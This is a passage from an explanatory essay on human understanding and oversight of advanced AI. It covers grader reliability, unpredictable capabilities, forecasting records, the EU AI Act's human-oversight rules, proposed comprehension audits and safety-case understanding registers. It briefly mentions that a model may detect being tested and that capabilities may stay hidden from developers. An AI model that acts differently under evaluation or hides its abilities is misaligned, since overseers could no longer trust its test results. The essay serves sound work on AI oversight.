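Another sign of a gap would be that experts study a machine's explanation and still can't solve a slightly different problem. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* suggest how to test for this. One asks for the Page time of a black hole in four dimensions, which the contributor adapted from a paper about five. Two weaker models found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A physicist who had read Astra's solution without understanding it could easily make the same kind of mistake with the next variation. Supervisors have long given such exercises to new graduate students, though Chandra and colleagues think this now makes sense only if the purpose is for the students to learn from the work.

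Experts' opinions of an explanation are easier to collect than results from a test on a new problem. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 reviewers grade anonymous solutions to ten problems in October. The best system solved nine, but a third of its answers received negative average scores, and the organisers judged the writing generally weak. Reviewers might give high marks to a smooth explanation that teaches nothing, so their opinions cannot replace the test.

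A test on a new problem can also mislead. People who fail it might have passed with a better teacher, and people who pass may have learned a recipe that works only for problems close to the original. To check for these possibilities, researchers would have to try several explanations and several kinds of new problem.

### Disagreement among graders

Experts would probably start to disagree about whether a machine's reasoning was sound if they could no longer follow it, but they already disagree a good deal. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six people marked 18 AI solutions to physics questions. Pairs of markers agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86 per cent on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43 per cent on which step was the first wrong one. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an error, for instance when a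 solution tried an approach and then abandoned it.

Disagreement is a useful warning only if someone has measured its normal level and sees it rise on comparable work. Agreement can also be misleading. Yeadon and colleagues gave AI graders solutions that ended in a wrong answer, along with a false key containing the same wrong answer. The graders caught far fewer errors than when they had no key. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact faulty step on its own. It passed 98 of those solutions as free of errors when given the false key, compared with two when given the true key.

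When the false key contradicted a sound solution, graders also often reported an error, usually in a particular step that was correct. Such a report looks like careful checking. If many graders receive the same false key, they may all agree on a wrong verdict because of it. Human experts might do the same, but this study did not test them.

### Why people may not notice

All these signs depend on somebody looking for them, and people tend to overestimate what they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked. After trying to explain the devices, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the "illusion of explanatory depth".

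Other people's knowledge can produce a similar illusion. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in 2016, people read about invented discoveries, such as rocks that glow. They rated their own understanding higher if they had read that scientists could explain the discovery, even though the text did not give the explanation. A scientist who can ask an AI system for an explanation at any time may overrate their own understanding in the same way, without ever asking.

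The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied this research to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warned that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may also think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, or treat a tool as neutral when it reflects the views of those who built it. If a whole field uses the same tools, fewer colleagues will be able to notice these mistakes.

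Their argument extends findings about people in general to scientists, but they did not measure scientists' understanding before and after using AI. Many of the mathematicians of 2026 openly said that they didn't understand the new proofs, which is partial evidence against the argument. But those proofs were famous and unpleasant to read. The illusion is more likely when someone reads a fluent two-page answer to a routine question and has no reason to explain it to anyone else.

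### Whether capabilities can be predicted

Developers could prepare for a gap if they knew in advance what a system would be able to do. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some capabilities of advanced systems are impossible to predict. He calls a system monitorable if an observer can accurately predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities the system might show. Capabilities can emerge from the interaction of many parts, so people may fail to predict them even if they understand each part. He thinks an AI observer would have the same difficulty.

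Yampolskiy adds that an observer has to consider every possible combination of capabilities, which for 20 capabilities means about a million. This overstates the difficulty, because an observer who predicts each capability separately needs only 20 yes-or-no answers. His point about interaction is stronger, and a case from May 2026 supports it. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the result. So the public model may have had this ability without anyone knowing, although a disproof is easier to find when you know that one exists.

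Yampolskiy's standard is very demanding, and he accepts that some specific capabilities may be predictable. People also don't need to predict everything to be safe. A company can test a finished model before releasing it, and again as users find better ways to draw out its abilities. The practical risk depends on how long a capability stays hidden and how much harm it could do in that time.

Trends can help too, but they predict scores better than they predict what models with those scores will be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Even with a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores, he would not have known when models would start to solve famous open problems.

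### Forecasts and what happened

Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table adds figures from Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and thezvi.

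| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad? | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| When will AI solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standard? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
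| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| When will someone prove the Riemann hypothesis? | 2035 (Metaculus, shortly before the proof) | November 2026 |

Between 20 April and 11 May, a panel forecast how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record at the time was an hour and a half, but a new model almost reached the panel's forecast before the survey closed.

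When Todd made his forecast, FrontierMath still contained the errors that Epoch AI later corrected, and even a perfect model might have scored well below 94 per cent. Part of the rise from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 therefore comes from the corrections. But the 40 per cent score, on the uncorrected version, had already beaten his forecast a year early.

People later made the best-known forecast about the Riemann hypothesis sound firmer than it was. About five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao said on a podcast that the problem needed something beyond current AI. As Zador reports it, Tao predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, which is not quite a date for a proof. Metaculus forecasters were expecting a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, though thezvi points out that many of them rarely update their numbers. Claude did no better when someone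 asked it about a 40-day period, giving a proof a 0.05 per cent chance and calling anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated".

One user, Myk, did get the date right, with a July story in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the proof. In the same story, somebody overturns Gödel's theorems the following February. If enough stories circulate, some will contain a correct date, so finding one afterwards is no evidence of foresight.

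Todd blames his errors partly on how he read the trend. He now uses a scale on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months reaches 64 per cent after two and a half years, but someone who expected it to gain two points every six months would have predicted 12. He had also assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again.

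Bold forecasts can still be wrong. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by this point. After the Riemann proof, the probability on a betting market that someone would settle another great problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50 within about a week. thezvi, who thought 5 per cent had been too low, called this an overreaction.

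### One date or a date for each field

Many forecasts give a single date for AI overtaking people. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

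This date is later because it requires AI to overtake people in every occupation. Suppose there are 100 occupations and, by some year, AI has a 95 per cent chance of having overtaken people in each. If the chances were independent, the probability that it had overtaken them in all 100 would be only 0.6 per cent. They are not independent, since the same models work in many occupations, but the date for the last occupation can still be decades after that for a typical one. A forecast of 2050 is therefore compatible with a large gap in mathematics in 2026.

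The record so far suggests that a gap would appear at different times in different fields. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes AI's early success in mathematics to its right-or-wrong answers, which let models learn from their mistakes. AI has progressed more slowly in physics, which uses much of the same mathematics. In October, Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI system working alone. Ansari and colleagues took the kind of agents that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics and tried them on several open problems in physics, but the agents could not fully solve any of them.

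In some fields a large gap may never appear. If events are mostly unpredictable, the best human forecasters may already be close to the limit, and AI would level off slightly above them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers this possibility but gives a roughly 70% chance that AI will go far beyond people.

The best argument for a single date is that all these abilities come from the same general models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the dates for testable fields could fall within a few years of each other. Fields where nobody can test the answers would still have different dates, because models there have less to learn from.

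In a field without tests, people would also find it harder to recognise when a gap had opened. Chandra and colleagues think current models have poor taste in research problems, because the problems they suggest dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. They are probably right about today's models, but a physicist might say the same about an excellent suggestion whose value no person could see, much as commentators doubted AlphaGo's move 37. A Go program can settle such a doubt in minutes, but finding out whether a research problem was worth choosing can take decades.

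## Rules that require human understanding: the EU AI Act and comprehension audits

An employer that uses AI to sort job applications needs someone who can catch the system's mistakes now rather than decades later. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes this a legal requirement, and it sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring borrowers and assisting in surgery among the high-risk uses.

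### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic advice. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely.

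Under Article 14, if a bank's software gives an applicant a credit score of 580, the loan officer has to know what 580 means and for which applicants the score is unreliable, perhaps recent immigrants with no local credit history. The officer must also be free to approve the loan despite the score, but doesn't have to know how the software arrived at it. The article therefore requires some ability to predict when the system will fail, and much less ability to explain what it does. A stricter rule would be hard to meet because, according to the Commission's own guide, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

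Article 14 is vague about how much a human overseer must understand. It requires that understanding only "as appropriate and proportionate", and includes no test of whether a particular overseer has it. One of its few exact rules covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can check that two people signed much more easily than whether either of them understood the match.

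Researchers from law, psychology and computer science have tried to make the requirement more concrete. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The minimum standard is that a person takes over when the system fails. A higher standard is that the person finds errors in its output, and the highest is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Several people can share the work. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a developer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients. But Gaube and colleagues warn that people sometimes cannot provide the oversight needed, and that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

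Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment delaying it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, such as medical devices.

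Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. A system on the market before its date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it unchanged without Article 14 ever applying.

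*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment only bought time and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. But Article 14 covers only systems in use, and the list of high-risk uses includes neither proving theorems nor writing the code that trains a new model. Even in 2028, Article 14 will not require anyone at an AI company to understand the code that the company's agents write.

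### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least that a person in a given role must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. Someone above it can find contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI system's output, rebuild the reasoning when the system fails, and recognise when to stop because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another, so a doctor who notices that an AI summary contradicts the blood tests but cannot work out another diagnosis is below the threshold.

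People don't have to be able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer may forget a language's syntax but has to know what must always be true when the program runs, for instance that it never charges a customer twice. Employers would occasionally test this understanding by taking the AI away. A programmer might look for a planted bug, or a doctor review a patient record with a deliberate error.

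If people cannot reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues want the employer to redesign the system, change the human role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. If the employer does none of these, the overseer is there mainly to take the blame.

They also argue that oversight collapses suddenly, because AI assistance hides the loss of understanding until the first serious anomaly exposes it. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and a sudden failure doesn't prove that a threshold exists. A driver whose eyesight slowly gets worse may have a first accident without warning. If understanding declines gradually, any minimum is partly a matter of choice, like the pass mark in a driving test. A minimum is still useful, but someone has to test people against it, and failing has to have a consequence.

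### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose both for companies developing the most advanced AI. They start from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval is meaningless if the person giving it does not understand the work.

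Independent auditors would work inside the company for months, follow its research and choose "contributions" to examine, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution might involve hundreds of agents, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it. The auditors could choose a contribution because it is important or new, because they have not examined that team recently, or because of a warning sign such as a fall in review comments. They would also choose some at random, and would have to complete those audits.

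The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice to prevent cramming. The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Only what people understood when they approved the work counts, and they must say if they learned something later. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer for each important part.

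The depth required depends on the subject:

| Depth | What staff have to understand |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and the process, including why they made their main decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, only as far as the industry generally understands them |

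The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If the gap in understanding is in a less important part, or exists because a colleague recently left, the team gets a conditional pass and a deadline for closing it. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause normally continues during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to pretend they understand.

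A fictional example in the paper shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. The score combines accuracy, a check for new faults and a safety test. The team leader explains the design well and says the program leaves out any version whose run stopped early. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in missing results with the median of the completed runs. A version that never took the safety test could therefore get a middling safety score and win. Colleagues had reviewed every change, but the team fails the audit because nobody knows whether this has happened.

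In another example, an engineer cannot explain a six-point swing in a test result and admits to having no good reason for discarding it. The team still passes because the engineer understands what the team did and what remains unknown. The audit doesn't test judgement, so a team could pass and still release something unsafe.

A bigger limitation is that the audit excuses staff from explaining a model's internals. This is unavoidable for now, because every team would otherwise fail, but it means a company could pass every audit while nobody there knew why its model behaved as it did. The audit addresses the volume gap in the code and experiments but leaves the opacity gap inside the model largely as it is.

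### How many audits are enough

The auditors can examine only a small sample of the work, but a small sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. Suppose a share *p* of all contributions would fail. One random audit misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*. If the audits are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

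1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 16 audits find a failure with a probability just under 99 per cent, and 17 take it over. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits are about as informative for a company with 100,000 contributions as for one with 1,000, so the number needed does not grow as agents produce more work. But audits only detect the problem; they don't remove it. If 5 per cent of 100,000 contributions would fail, the company has 5,000 that nobody properly understands, and 90 audits would find only four or five of them.

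The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, a failure rate of 25 per cent looks like 12.5 per cent, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. A clean record can also be misleading, because if a tenth of contributions would fail, 17 random audits still have a 17 per cent chance of finding no failures.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. One aim is to test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90 per cent of the time. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found few gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the test was poor. Planting a known gap would help tell these apart, for example by having auditors examine a team on code its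 members had never seen.

### The person who makes the decision

Comprehension audits examine the people who did the work. The executive who decides whether to release or use a system may be someone else, and usually relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can now write a coherent safety case without anybody understanding it.

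Under the August 2026 proposal, the decision-maker signs a personal statement that their understanding is sufficient. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this was the right decision to consider. The decision-maker must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and say how it would need to be revised. One suggested test is to respond to a plausible but faulty argument written by a machine.

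No executive can do all this for every part of a complex system, so the proposal allows "warranted deference". The decision-maker may rely on an expert, but has to state what role that part plays and why the expert deserves trust. The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision depends on something they do not understand, they have to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not make the decision.

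The register is a useful addition to the other proposals because it shows what people don't understand before anything goes wrong. It still depends on people recognising the gaps in their understanding, which they often misjudge. The tests are meant to correct this, but Barrett and colleagues have not yet given them to anyone. Over 12 weeks, a small team played the roles of experts and decision-maker at an imaginary robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They could not make a convincing safety case for the original plan, and ended up asking whether to invest in better controls and evidence instead of whether to deploy the agent.

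The trial also did not settle how far people can defer to someone else's understanding. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If the engineers rely on an AI system's explanation, there may be nobody in the chain who understands the part that matters.

### The case against requiring comprehension

Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Banning it until someone could explain it would have harmed patients. Critics of comprehension requirements can argue that AI is similar, and that testing what a system does protects people better. If humans cannot understand some useful ideas, a comprehension rule would ban them, including any that would save lives.

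Human overseers can also make results worse. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99 per cent right. Its overseer corrects half of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions. That removes 50 errors and adds 198, so the total rises from 100 to 248. In this example, the overseer helps only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions.

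Formal proof can protect better than human understanding. For the Riemann hypothesis, people could read the incorrect proof but not the correct one. AI reviewers also have an advantage because they can read every line of code.

These are good reasons not to require comprehension everywhere, but each alternative has limits. A trial of aspirin tests the same drug that pharmacies sell, but companies replace their AI models every few months, and a model may detect that it is being tested. A formal proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody can write one for "this training data will not make the model dishonest". Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate, though they would accept less human oversight given a strong safety case. They note that Recursive, a start-up that wants AI to improve itself,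 acknowledges that doing so safely is an open research problem.

The alternatives also require some human understanding, because somebody has to know what a test measures, what a formal statement means or what an AI reviewer checks for. There is usually much less to learn about these checks than about the work itself, so regulators could often require people to understand only the checks. That may be enough for a new button on a company's website, which the company can test and remove within minutes if it fails. The case for requiring people to understand the work itself is strongest for the code that trains the next model, because flaws there are much harder to find and undo.

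### What a waiting period would allow

Understanding an AI system takes time, and AI companies compete to move quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and testing by outsiders, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

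The waiting period would delay the point at which a stronger model starts adding to the work that people have to understand. Auditors who already knew the company could complete 17 audits in 60 days or 25 in 90, at the pilot's planned rate of two a week. If a quarter of contributions were not properly understood, the auditors would almost certainly find at least one such contribution in 17 audits. If the share were only 5 per cent, the chance would be 58 per cent after 60 days and 72 per cent after 90.

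Ninety days would be a short time to study anything as difficult as the Riemann proof, which could take one person several years to check. It might be enough to learn what a new model can do and how the company built it, but not why it behaves as it does.

Outside testing would not fill that gap by itself, because evaluators can measure a model's abilities without checking whether its developers understand their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which comprehension auditors would also need. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither promise includes testing what staff understand. A pause after a failed audit lasts until somebody can answer the questions, unlike a fixed wait, which can end without anyone having used it to learn.
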